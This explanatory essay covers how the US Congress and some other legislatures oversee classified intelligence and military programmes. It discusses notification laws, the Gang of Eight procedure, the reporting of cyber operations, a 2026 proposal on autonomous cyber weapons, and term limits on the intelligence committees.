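# How legislatures oversee secret executive programmes, and what changes when the programme uses frontier AI

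## What legislative oversight of secret programmes is, and why it is hard

In legislative oversight of secret programmes, an elected legislature supervises government activities that the executive has classified, so that only approved people may know of their existence, content or cost. Typical examples are spy satellites, the interception of foreign communications and some weapons projects. The legislature funds these activities and writes the laws that govern them, as it does for roads or pensions, and voters expect it to find out whether officials obey those laws and spend the money sensibly. For secret programmes, it has to rely largely on information from those same officials. Most of the published evidence on how well this works comes from the United States Congress.

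The US Constitution does not mention oversight. Oleszek (2004), in *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function*, traces the power to the framers' assumption that a body that makes laws may also check whether officials carry them out. In 1946 Congress passed a law requiring its committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their field. Authorising committees approve programmes, set policy and review how agencies run the programmes. Appropriating committees provide the money and review how agencies spend it.

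### The rules of secrecy

President Barack Obama set the current US rules on classification in *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official who classifies information must judge that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The official labels it Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". For decades the executive kept even total intelligence spending secret, for example, and in 2011 it still released little more than that total, according to the political scientist Amy Zegart in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, but only someone who can read the document can notice when they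 do.

Three conditions govern access. A person needs an official finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know".

The finding of eligibility is commonly called a clearance. Members of Congress have access by virtue of their office, without vetting, but their staff must be vetted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each member of the House may have at most two cleared personal aides, and neither may have access to sensitive compartmented information, the category that covers much of the most closely held intelligence. Senators may also have two cleared personal aides, or three if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services or Foreign Relations. A representative can therefore leave a closed briefing with nobody in their own office who may lawfully discuss it.

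Need to know is the judgement that a particular person requires a particular piece of information for their work. A naval engineer with a security clearance, for example, does not need the name of an informant in a foreign ministry. The same test applies to elected members. When a representative from outside the House intelligence committee asks to attend one of its closed sessions, the chair decides after consulting the senior minority member. The answer can be a refusal, a briefing in place of the documents, partial access or full access. The committee also decides whether the visitor may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and the executive can ask for limits. By contrast, the House Armed Services Committee's rules are meant to ensure access for any member of the House who asks and has a need to know. The Congressional Research Service notes that much of this rests on chamber rules, custom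 and informal agreements with executive officials.

A special access programme is a classified programme with stricter access rules than its classification level alone requires. The F-117 stealth aircraft, a well-known example, first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988. Under the 2009 order, only a handful of officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create such a programme on their own authority. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules would not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small. For the most sensitive programmes, an agency head may limit access even within the Information Security Oversight Office, the executive's own monitor of the classification system, to its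 director.

Covert action is US government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or acknowledged. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) gives the example of Iran in 1953, where President Eisenhower authorised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to orchestrate the overthrow of an elected government. No statute then required him to tell Congress. Covert action differs from a clandestine operation, which is itself concealed, because its effects may be visible to everyone while officials hide who is behind them. The legal definition excludes ordinary intelligence collection. It also excludes "traditional military activities", which the armed services committees oversee, however secret they are. The intelligence committees oversee covert action.

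Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that US agencies are to set a threshold of cyber capability above which a model officially counts as a "covered frontier model". An internal evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour that its developer runs or commissions and does not have to publish.

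### How the American system arose

For almost three decades after the CIA was founded in 1947, the chairs of the congressional armed services and appropriations committees supervised it through small subcommittees with few staff and no secure place to keep papers. Representative Albin Norblad, a member of the House Armed Services subcommittee, said in 1963 that it met once a year for two hours and accomplished "virtually nothing". Oleszek writes that most other members of Congress voted for billions of dollars in intelligence spending, hidden in the accounts of the Defense Department and other agencies, without any idea of the amounts or purposes.

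Agency secrecy was only part of the reason. In 1973 the CIA director, James Schlesinger, tried to give Senator John Stennis a full account of the agency's operations abroad. According to Johnson's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003), Stennis stopped him: "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" Later historical work cited by Oleszek suggests that Congress may have done more oversight in these years than such recollections imply, but nobody describes a system in which it regularly examined what the CIA did.

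Disclosures in 1974 changed the system. Congress learned that the CIA had worked to overthrow President Salvador Allende of Chile, although the agency had earlier told it otherwise, and at the end of the year *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. Congress passed the first notification law, the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which President Ford signed on 30 December. It barred spending on CIA operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the President found each one important to national security and reported it to the relevant committees.

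Two select committees followed in 1975, under Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike. That year's inquiries uncovered plots to assassinate foreign leaders, illegal mail opening and wiretaps, and intelligence files on more than a million Americans. Church's committee also obtained documents on Cointelpro, a programme in which the Federal Bureau of Investigation ran smear campaigns against civil rights activists, opponents of the Vietnam War and white supremacists. Church called the agencies' immunity from congressional oversight "a basic reason for the failures, inefficiencies and misdeeds of the past" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, 2018).

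The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee, the Select Committee on Intelligence, in May 1976, and the House created its Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in July 1977. Both had to overcome resistance from the intelligence agencies and from the armed services committees, which kept oversight of tactical military intelligence. The judiciary committees kept oversight of the FBI, and the appropriations committees kept control of funding. In 2004 the national commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 called the resulting oversight system "dysfunctional".

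Other parliaments have their own oversight bodies. Britain has the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, whose members come from both houses. The German Bundestag elects a Parliamentary Oversight Panel, the *Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium*, from among its members. Canada has had a National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians since 2017, and its members, unlike US legislators, must obtain a security clearance. Australia's counterpart is the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security.

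### What oversight is for, and why nobody can measure it well

Zegart interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and found wide agreement on four purposes of oversight. Overseers should make sure intelligence activities stay within the law, set strategic direction and funding so that resources match priorities, examine and improve current programmes, and inform the public about what the secret agencies do for national security.

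People weighted these purposes differently depending on their jobs. Legislators and their staff put legality first, while intelligence officials stressed the public role, by which they mostly meant public support. A member who sees the committee as a source of direction and money for the agencies will run a different hearing from one who sees it as a check on their power. Johnson found both types in the record, with some members shielding the agencies and others cross-examining them in detail. Informing the public is the hardest purpose to reconcile with classification, because a committee that has learned something important is often not allowed to repeat it, even to colleagues.

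Judging success is harder still. People who want different things from an agency will disagree about what good supervision of it looks like. Zegart compares this to offshore drilling, where an environmental group and an oil company would each describe a different ideal regulator. Much of the work also leaves no trace, because it happens in phone calls and emails between committee staff and agency officials. The most awkward problem is that officials may change their plans because they anticipate oversight. Intelligence officials speak of "the threat of the green felt table", meaning the witness table at a hearing. An official who expects to have to defend a scheme there may drop it, so there is no hearing and no record. This may be the most effective kind of oversight, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from an absence of oversight.

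This affects how much we can infer from the available numbers. Zegart counted the hearings of fifteen congressional committees in five sample years between 1985 and 2005, and the intelligence committees ranked last in every year but one. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, including closed ones, compared with 77 for Energy and Commerce and 104 for Foreign Affairs. The Senate intelligence committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 118 for Senate Foreign Relations. The bill counts are weak evidence, because the intelligence committees do much of their legislating through one annual authorisation act. The hearing counts are better evidence, but a low count could in principle mean that officials were behaving well because they feared being called to testify. However, nearly everyone Zegart interviewed, both those who conducted oversight and those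 subject to it, thought that oversight was bad and getting worse. Deterrence also requires officials to believe that the committee might find out what they are doing, and officials running a secret programme may not believe that.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of legislative oversight. Johnson gives their definitions. In police-patrol oversight Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, hoping to catch violations and, by being seen to look, to discourage them. In fire-alarm oversight Congress waits for complaints before it acts. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

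McCubbins and Schwartz thought that Congress relied mostly on alarms, and with good reason. Patrols take time and mostly find nothing, whereas with alarms other people do the searching and the legislator gets the credit for helping. The political scientist Joel Aberbach later found more patrolling than alarm-answering in the domestic fields he studied. He attributed this to voters who had lost faith in government after Vietnam and Watergate and rewarded members for finding fault with existing programmes.

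Neither account carries over easily to classified work. Fire-alarm oversight depends on people who are close enough to see a problem and free to report it, and classification removes most of them. The disclosures of 1974 did raise an alarm and led to the present committees, but some of the practices they exposed had already been going on for years. That leaves patrolling. The committees have the legal powers for it, but their members lack the incentive Aberbach describes because they can seldom tell voters what they found. Patrolling also requires the committees to know which programmes exist.

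### Three obstacles

Oleszek names secrecy, complexity and a "dearth of outside assistance" as the constraints specific to intelligence oversight. Each corresponds to a different way oversight can fail, and public debate tends not to distinguish between them.

An overseer may not be told that a programme exists. If nobody told Congress about the 1953 operation in Iran while it was being planned, Congress could not ask questions about it then. Rules on notification and access address this problem.

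Legislators may also be told about a programme and not understand it. Zegart imagines the executive briefing Congress fully and immediately on every intelligence programme. She argues that oversight probably would not improve much, partly because the intelligence committees have little budgetary power to back their demands, and partly because a briefing is only as good as the questions members ask, and good questions take expertise. She has not tested this argument, and it depends on the briefings staying closed. If outsiders could read them too, some would supply questions that members had missed. Still, the argument gives reason to doubt that disclosure to a committee is enough.

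In practice the two failures are hard to tell apart, and officials can exploit this. In the 1980s the Senate intelligence committee accused the CIA director, William Casey, of not keeping it informed about covert activities in Central America. The CIA replied that members and staff had failed to ask for the pertinent information. According to Oleszek, Casey warned the senators that they would get the right answers only if they asked the right questions. On that view an agency may withhold whatever its overseers do not know enough to request, so overseers who do not understand a subject can also be kept from the facts about it.

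The last difficulty is the lack of outside sources. A committee that supervises farm policy or banking hears from companies, campaigners, academics and reporters, many of whom know the subject better than its members do and have reasons to contradict the department. They can tell the committee that something is happening, explain what it means and dispute the official version. Security rules keep nearly all such people away from intelligence, which makes both of the other problems worse. In 2004 a member of the House intelligence committee, whom Oleszek quotes, complained that no outside organisation was providing consistent oversight, that whistle-blowing was not a respected tradition in the intelligence world, and that there was "nobody else to help".

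## Learning that a programme exists

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how large a programme can grow before the legislature funding it learns what it is. It cost the United States about two billion dollars by the end of the Second World War and employed more than 100,000 people. The War Department drew the early money from broad headings in the Army's budget that didn't separate it from other war spending, and Congress voted the funds without knowing their purpose.

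One committee came close to finding out in 1943, when Senator Harry Truman's special committee on waste in war production began to ask about a huge construction site in Washington State. That June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned Truman and told him that the plant belonged to a secret project, and Truman agreed to leave it alone.

By early 1944 the project needed more money than the department could easily conceal. In February Stimson and two colleagues explained it to three leaders of the House, and in June officials briefed four senators. These seven helped get the money approved without open debate. In May 1945, after members of the House Appropriations Committee had pressed for more information, five of them toured the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They could confirm from the visit that the money had gone into real buildings and machinery, but not whether the bomb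 would work or whether a cheaper process would have been enough.

No statute required Stimson to tell any of them. Congress has since passed notification laws, which require the executive to tell named legislators about an activity, usually within a set time. These laws differ a good deal in whom they cover and whether the legislators are told before or after the event.

### The general duty and the presidential finding

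As a general rule, the executive must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), President Jimmy Carter used the phrase in a 1978 executive order, and Congress put it into statute in 1980, when it also repealed the Hughes-Ryan amendment and confined reports on covert action to those committees.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, section 3092 of Title 50, now sets the reporting rules for most intelligence work. The Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies must tell the committees about their activities, including any "significant anticipated intelligence activity" and any significant failure. They must also hand over information that either committee requests, including the legal basis for what an agency is doing. Reports on planned activities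 and failures must be in writing and explain why the matter is significant.

The duty applies only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters". The agencies initially decide what that means, and they also decide which activities are significant enough to report unprompted. The section sets no deadline, though an official who waits three months to report a failure has arguably not kept the committees "currently" informed.

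The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (section 3093) sets stricter rules for covert action. The President must first make a "finding" that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing, although in an emergency the President may decide first and write it within 48 hours. It must name every agency that will take a significant part, and state whether the government expects to use third parties outside its control, such as a foreign intelligence service. A finding cannot approve an operation after the fact or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute, and no agency may spend money on a covert action without one.

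The President must then ensure that the intelligence committees receive the finding in writing, as soon as possible and before the operation starts. The same rule applies to any significant change to an operation. In deciding whether a change is significant, the President must consider, among other things, the risk to life, the cost and the likely damage to diplomatic relations if the operation became public.

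The committees cannot veto a covert action they are notified about. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that Senator Howard Baker secured a provision in the 1980 law making clear that individual covert actions do not need Congress's approval. The committees can object, and they can later decline to refill the CIA's contingency reserve, which usually pays for a covert action at the start. Prior notice lets them argue while the President can still change the plan.

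### When only eight people hear

The President may restrict a finding to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight, if he determines that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The eight are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. The President may add other congressional leaders.

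The Gang of Eight exception began as an attempt to get more notice from the executive. In 1980 President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees in advance about an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, because he feared disclosure. Most members reportedly accepted this. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, saw it as a sign of distrust and suggested that future administrations tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress created the procedure later that year.

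In 2010 Congress tightened the conditions. The President must now give the eight members his reasons in writing. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to every member of both committees or send the eight a new statement explaining why it must stay restricted. He can do this repeatedly, so the law sets no final date for opening the finding. However, he must also tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. This is an improvement because every member of the two committees should at least know that there is something they have not seen.

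The President can also proceed without giving anyone in Congress prior notice. He must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the statute does not define "timely". In the Iran-Contra affair, Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua. In January 1986, President Reagan signed a finding on the arms sales that directed the CIA not to inform Congress. Press reports revealed the sales that November.

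These two exceptions together have an odd result. A President who tells nobody in Congress beforehand must later tell both committees in full, while one who tells the eight members may keep the details among them for as long as he renews his reasons.

### Military programmes and operations

The executive reports most military secrets to a different group of legislators, the armed services and appropriations committees. The law calls these the defence committees, and they receive the reports under Title 10 of the US Code.

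The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* (section 119) bars the Defense Department from starting a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees and 30 days have passed. Every year the Secretary of Defense must report each programme's purpose, its cost to date and its expected cost over the coming years. For a new programme, the Secretary must also list existing ones with similar technology or a similar mission, which gives the committees some chance of spotting duplication.

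The Secretary may leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. He must then give the omitted information to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee, at most twelve people even if the appropriations subcommittees on defence count separately. The section does not let him waive the notice or the 30-day wait. A parallel provision in the U.S. Code applies the same wait to programmes that the department protects with "alternative compensatory control measures", another form of restricted access, but the Secretary can invoke an exception.

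The Secretary of Defense can notify Congress of individual operations after they happen. Section 130f of Title 10 in the U.S. Code allows 48 hours after a "sensitive military operation" to notify the defence committees in writing. The term includes raids to kill or capture a particular person and missions to free someone from hostile forces.

Cyber operations can fall under either the intelligence rules or the military ones. Suppose the US government wants to disable the computers of a foreign port without anyone knowing who did it. The CIA could do this as a covert action, or US Cyber Command could do it as a clandestine military operation, and the code, target and damage could be the same. Under a provision Congress added in 2018 to the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, section 394, the military operation counts as a traditional military activity and so falls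 outside the covert action rules. The military route is available only for certain purposes, but these are broad and include deterring attacks on the United States and carrying out plans made in anticipation of hostilities. Watford (2024), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, argues that the old division between military activity and intelligence collection is outdated in cyberspace because the two are hard to tell apart there. Even so, whether an operation is classed as covert action or military activity still determines who may authorise it and who must be told about it.

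| How the government runs the port operation | Who must hear of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action, ordinary rule | Both intelligence committees | In writing, before it starts |
| Covert action, restricted access | The Gang of Eight, with a general description for other committee members | The eight hear before it starts |
| Military operation that counts as sensitive, or that uses an approved cyber weapon | The defence committees | In writing, within 48 hours afterwards |
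| Any other military cyber operation | The defence committees | At the next quarterly briefing |

Whether a military cyber operation counts as sensitive depends largely on the department's own estimates. Under section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, an operation is sensitive if it targets a terrorist group or a country with which the United States is not openly fighting, and the department rates one of several risks as medium or high. These risks include collateral effects, political retaliation and unintended detection. The department must notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive operation. Section 396 requires the same notice whenever the military uses a cyber capability that a military department has approved as a weapon under international law. If the department considers an operation low-risk and the operation uses no approved weapon, the department can wait until the quarterly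 briefing to report it.

An official who chooses between these routes also chooses which committees are told. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether officials choose a route to avoid a particular committee, and officials may have good operational reasons for preferring soldiers or spies. Either way, one set of committees can object beforehand while the other can only ask questions afterwards, and neither automatically sees what the other sees. The Senate has a partial remedy, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Since 2004 the chair and senior minority member of its Armed Services Committee have sat on its intelligence committee without a vote.

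### Why presidents tell so few people

Presidents of both parties have defended restricted notification. In 2009 the House intelligence committee voted to abolish the Gang of Eight provision and let each intelligence committee write its own rules for limited briefings. The Obama administration said that the president's advisers would recommend a veto, and the House accepted the Senate's milder changes.

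The executive most often argues that each additional person who knows about an operation could leak it, and that leaks can kill people. Congress has accepted this argument within limits. When its negotiators revised the law in 1991, they wrote that the President should use the Gang of Eight only for operations of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. They also expected the executive to restrict knowledge just as tightly among its own officials. Legislators can therefore fairly test the argument by asking how many people already know. If hundreds of officials and contractors do, telling the few dozen members of two committees adds little risk. Outsiders cannot apply this test because they don't know how many people have been told, but the Gang of Eight could ask.

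The need for speed is a good reason to delay notice when a rescue has to begin within hours, but not to keep the rest of the committee waiting for months.

The argument from presidential power is that the Constitution entitles the President to withhold notice, whatever a statute requires. The Congressional Research Service reads the "timely fashion" clause as recognising such an authority. Of the three arguments, only this one would still apply if Congress never leaked and the President could always reach it immediately, which may be why presidents are reluctant to give it up.

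Defenders of the procedure add that the eight are powerful enough to take their concerns straight to the President and to try to cut off the money. Critics reply that the eight "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss what they have heard with colleagues on the committee. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that observers described some limited notifications as oral and often cursory. A party leader who hears a technical programme described once, without staff, is unlikely to notice what the briefer left out. Cutting off the money is also hard, because the eight need votes from colleagues and are not allowed to explain the problem to them.

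The critics are more convincing about long, complicated programmes than about a single strike, where the main question is whether the attack is wise and an experienced politician may need little help to judge. They also blame the statute for stopping members from taking notes or consulting staff, which section 3093 does not do. The law's sponsors in 1980 expected the eight to decide when the full committees should be told, under procedures that the committees would write. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules, and according to participants in Congress, any that exist came about at the executive's insistence. The committees could write their own, though the executive might respond by telling the eight less.

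### Disputes of 2025 and 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Mediaite's *WH Says 'Gang of Eight' Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes* quotes the White House saying that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called all eight members of the group beforehand and reached seven. Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?* reports that Rubio had also briefed the group on 24 February, which gave them some earlier warning. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, still accused President Donald Trump of "acts of war unauthorized by Congress". He and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, had been planning to force a vote on limiting Trump's power to strike Iran.

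Their complaint was about approval, and notifying members of Congress is not the same as getting Congress's approval. The Gang of Eight procedure in section 3093 covers covert action, but the White House had used the same group for an open attack. Secrecy is a fair reason for telling only eight people when an attack will happen, but a poor one for keeping Congress out of the wider question of war with Iran, which Massie and Khanna were already preparing to put to a public vote.

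Mint reports that the Gang of Eight was briefed on the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 5 January 2026, after it had taken place. If the armed forces carried out the raid under their own authority, section 130f required only written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours afterwards. Members who wanted to be told beforehand may have had reason to complain, but no legal case.

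According to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, members of Congress and their staff briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. This happened in the days after the US intervention in Iran in June 2025, and again after Maduro's capture. Gabbard's team had accused legislators of leaking to the press.

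Both operations were public by then, so neither surprise nor speed was at stake. The fear of leaks remained, but the article gives no evidence for the accusation, and the office cut off people whom nobody had accused by name. *مسؤولون* ("Officials"), Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic version of the same Reuters report, states that Gabbard's office also stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections in 2025, and that Jay Clayton resumed the briefings after he took over as director in August 2026. If these anonymous accounts are right, the person in charge decided in practice whether to fulfil the duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". Section 3092 sets no deadline that would have forced the reports to resume and no penalty for stopping them.

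### Other legislatures and operations in progress

With exceptions, US law lets a committee learn of a covert action before it begins. Malik, Nayak and colleagues argue in their October 2026 preprint, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, that this is unusual. The preprint concerns cyber weapons that can act without a person approving each attack. They scored six oversight bodies in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Australia and India on five dimensions: a statutory right to classified material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, the ability to publish findings, and a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations.

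Five of the six oversight bodies have some statutory access to secrets and can meet in private. India's Standing Committee on Defence has no statutory right of access. The laws granting access often exclude particular operations, especially ones in progress (Malik and colleagues). Australia's law excludes particular operations from its committee's functions, whether they are past, current or proposed. The French delegation may not see current operations or the government's instructions for them. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee may examine an operation if both it and the Prime Minister are satisfied that the operation is over. Germany's panel supervises three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. The government may also refuse to give the panel information that concerns the core of executive responsibility.

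They conclude that at most one of the six, the American committees, could lawfully receive notice of a particular autonomous cyber operation today, and then only if the government ran it as an intelligence activity. They suggest that this limit exists because governments agreed to share secrets with legislators on the understanding that the legislators would not second-guess operations under way.

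The general pattern is plausible, but the count is less certain. The scores are the researchers' own reading of the statutes. To check them, the researchers had three instances of a language model score the bodies separately. The instances agreed closely with one another and also counted one, but they matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53 per cent of cases. Copies of one model may also misread a statute in the same way, and the researchers accept that the exercise does not replace a second human coder. Their account of Britain leaves out part of the Justice and Security Act 2013, which also lets the committee consider an operation if the Prime Minister asks it to or if an agency volunteers the information. A law that stops a committee from reviewing an operation may still let a minister tell the committee that the operation exists.

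They like Canada's arrangement best, though they did not score Canada. Its committee may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons for blocking a review, and the block lasts only until the activity ends.

Their proposal builds on this by requiring the executive to notify a designated committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for an offensive cyber operation that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had completed their internal reviews and assessed proportionality, and would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. It would not include the underlying classified evidence. The minister could postpone the committee's full review while the operation ran, but would have to give reasons. The committee could later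 question the technical reviewers in person, and the public would eventually see a censored summary.

Malik and colleagues present the American part of this as a tightening of existing law because they wrongly believe that the military reports its cyber operations only in aggregate, once a quarter. They overlook sections 395 and 396, which already require written notice of sensitive operations and of the use of cyber weapons within 48 hours. Section 394 expressly preserves the duty in section 395. They also write that the full intelligence committees must learn of a restricted covert action within a limited time, although the President can keep renewing the 180-day period.

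The department must currently notify the committee within 48 hours of the end of an operation. Under the proposal, it would have to do so within 72 hours of authorising one. The committee would hear in time to object if the operation took weeks to prepare, but might hear later than it does now if the operation started within the hour. The new duty would also apply whether or not the department had rated the operation as risky.

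The historical evidence for the proposal is thin. Malik and colleagues rely on a journalist's book for their claim that no congressional committee was briefed before the deployment of Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges and that they attribute to the United States and Israel. Notifications of covert action are secret, so their absence from public accounts is weak evidence that none took place. The claim could also be true if only the Gang of Eight had been briefed, since the eight are not a committee. Their other two cases are a Russian and a Chinese operation, and they say that China has no institution that could have received a notice.

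The scheme's main weakness is that, in its first form, the duty to notify arises only after the executive has completed an internal finding of responsibility, so officials could avoid it by never making the finding. The paper recognises this and proposes attaching the duty to the authorisation itself. Even then, the committee would depend on the executive to acknowledge that it had authorised something of the kind the law covers.

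## How long members serve: term limits and knowledge

New members of an intelligence committee usually have nearly everything to learn about intelligence. Zegart searched the biographies of the 535 members of Congress sitting in 2009 and found only two who had ever worked in an intelligence agency. On the armed services committees, typically a third or more of the members have served in the military. One committee aide told her that veterans aren't instant experts on current issues, but they at least know the rank structure and can start asking questions. Members of the intelligence committees mostly have to learn such basics after they join, and how much they learn depends partly on how long they can stay.

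Nearly all congressional committees let members stay indefinitely. Zegart counted five exceptions among 52 committees in the 2009–10 Congress: the budget and ethics committees of both chambers and the House intelligence committee.

### The rules in the two chambers

The House limits service on its intelligence committee and the Senate does not, although some websites have it the other way round.

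The U.S. House of Representatives has limited members' time on the committee since creating it, but the length of the limit has changed. Under *H. Res. 658* (1977), which created the committee, members could serve no more than six years in a row, not counting the Congress then in session. The House also wanted at least four newcomers on the committee in each Congress from 1981 onwards, as far as practicable. It adopted a four-term limit only in January 1995, although Zegart dates that limit to 1977. A summary in the Congressional Record (1995) describes the change as an increase from three terms.

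The current U.S. *Rules of the House of Representatives*, for 2025 and 2026, limit a member to serving on the committee in four of any six successive Congresses. Each Congress lasts two years, so someone who serves eight years without a break must sit out the next four before returning. Service for less than a full session, roughly a year, does not count toward the limit.

The limit doesn't apply to the chair or the senior minority member. In 1995 the House gave them only a narrow exception, which could add one more Congress to their service, and in 2003 it removed their limit altogether. They also belong to the Gang of Eight, so the House members who hear about the most sensitive covert actions can be veterans even when their colleagues are new. Party rules can still limit their time in these posts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Select Committee on Intelligence*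 (2005), House Republicans at that time limited members to three consecutive terms as chair or senior minority member of a committee.

The House could drop the limit without the agreement of the Senate or the President. It adopts its rules every two years, and in January 2025 it followed custom and readopted the previous rules with amendments, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* explains. The limit continues because a majority in each new House readopts it with the other rules.

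According to a U.S. Senate report from 1976, the Senate considered a six-year limit when it designed its intelligence committee that year. It settled on eight years. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission advised Congress to abolish term limits so that members could build up experience. Senator Trent Lott introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 445* (2004), which originally only struck out the subsection containing the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* records that a bipartisan group of 22 senators supported the change and that the Senate Rules Committee approved it by 12 votes to none. The full Senate passed it on 9 October 2004 as part of a larger reorganisation, and the limit ended when the next Congress met in January 2005.

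### How long members actually stayed

Zegart used official congressional directories to trace who sat on the intelligence, armed services and banking committees between 1975 and 2008, and calculated the share of members who served ten years or more.

| Committee | Senate members with ten or more years | House members with ten or more years |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
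| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

The longest-serving member of the House Armed Services Committee spent thirty years on it, and a dozen others served for twenty or more. The longest anyone served on the House intelligence committee was twelve years. In 1993, 11 of that committee's 19 members were new to it.

The choice of a ten-year threshold produces much of the contrast that makes the House figure of 5 per cent look so bad. Ten years is longer than an eight-year limit normally allows, and for most of the period the House limit was six years. A few members could reach ten years by leaving and coming back, or later by becoming chair, but the rule prevented everyone else from doing so. The low figure is therefore evidence that the House enforced its limit. Zegart did not compare what long-serving and short-serving members did, so we can't tell from the figure whether the committee supervised the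 agencies any worse as a result.

The Senate figure has a similar problem. The eight-year limit applied until the start of 2005, so only the last four years of her data cover a committee without a term limit. A senator who joined in 2005 could not have served ten years by 2008, when the data end.

She also found that most members of the House intelligence committee served for four years or less. This finding is more useful, because a limit of six or eight years can't easily explain such short service. Some members will have lost an election, retired or moved to another committee, and some may still have been serving when the data ended. Abolishing the limit would help only the minority who stay long enough to reach it.

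### What a limit does to a committee's knowledge

Senator Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate intelligence committee, said in October 2004 that learning the basics usually "exhausts half" of a member's eight years. He was speaking on the Senate floor in the week the Senate voted to end its eight-year limit on committee service. This is one experienced politician's estimate, but it can be used to work out roughly what a committee loses by having a limit.

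Suppose that learning the job takes L years, that every member serves for T years, and that new members arrive at an even rate. Each member spends the first L years learning and the remaining T − L years knowing the subject. The share of the committee that has finished learning at any time is therefore (T − L)/T, or 1 − L/T. If T is no longer than L, the share is zero.

On a committee of 24 with eight-year terms, for example, three members leave and three arrive each year. If learning the job takes four years, Graham's figure, twelve of the 24 are still learning at any time. If members served twelve years, two would arrive each year and eight would still be learning.

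| Years needed to learn | Everyone serves 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 83% | 88% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 6 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 63% |

Once members serve at least as long as the job takes to learn, each extra four years of service raises the share of experienced members by less than the previous four. With Graham's estimate, moving from four years to eight raises that share from zero to half, whereas moving from twelve to sixteen adds only eight percentage points. A short limit reduces the share more when the subject is harder to learn. If learning takes six years, an eight-year limit leaves only a quarter of members experienced, and extending the limit to twelve years doubles that share.

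The assumption that everyone serves equally long is the least realistic, given how many House members left early. Suppose instead that half of new members leave after four years and the other half stay for eight. Each pair gives the committee twelve years of service, of which only the longer-serving member's last four come after learning, so a third of the committee is past learning at any time. If the House abolished the limit and the longer-serving half stayed for twelve years, that share would rise to a half. Keeping the early leavers for the full eight years would raise it just as much, without changing the limit.

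The calculation also assumes that members gain their knowledge all at once, after a fixed time on the committee. In practice members learn at different speeds, and some bring relevant knowledge with them. The House rules reserve at least one seat each for members of the appropriations, armed services, foreign affairs and judiciary committees, and someone who has dealt with military satellites on the armed services committee won't start from nothing. Others may learn very little however long they stay, because they don't read the classified documents. Members have to read these in a secure room, and one intelligence committee aide estimated to Zegart that fewer than half of them came in to do so.

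### The case for rotation

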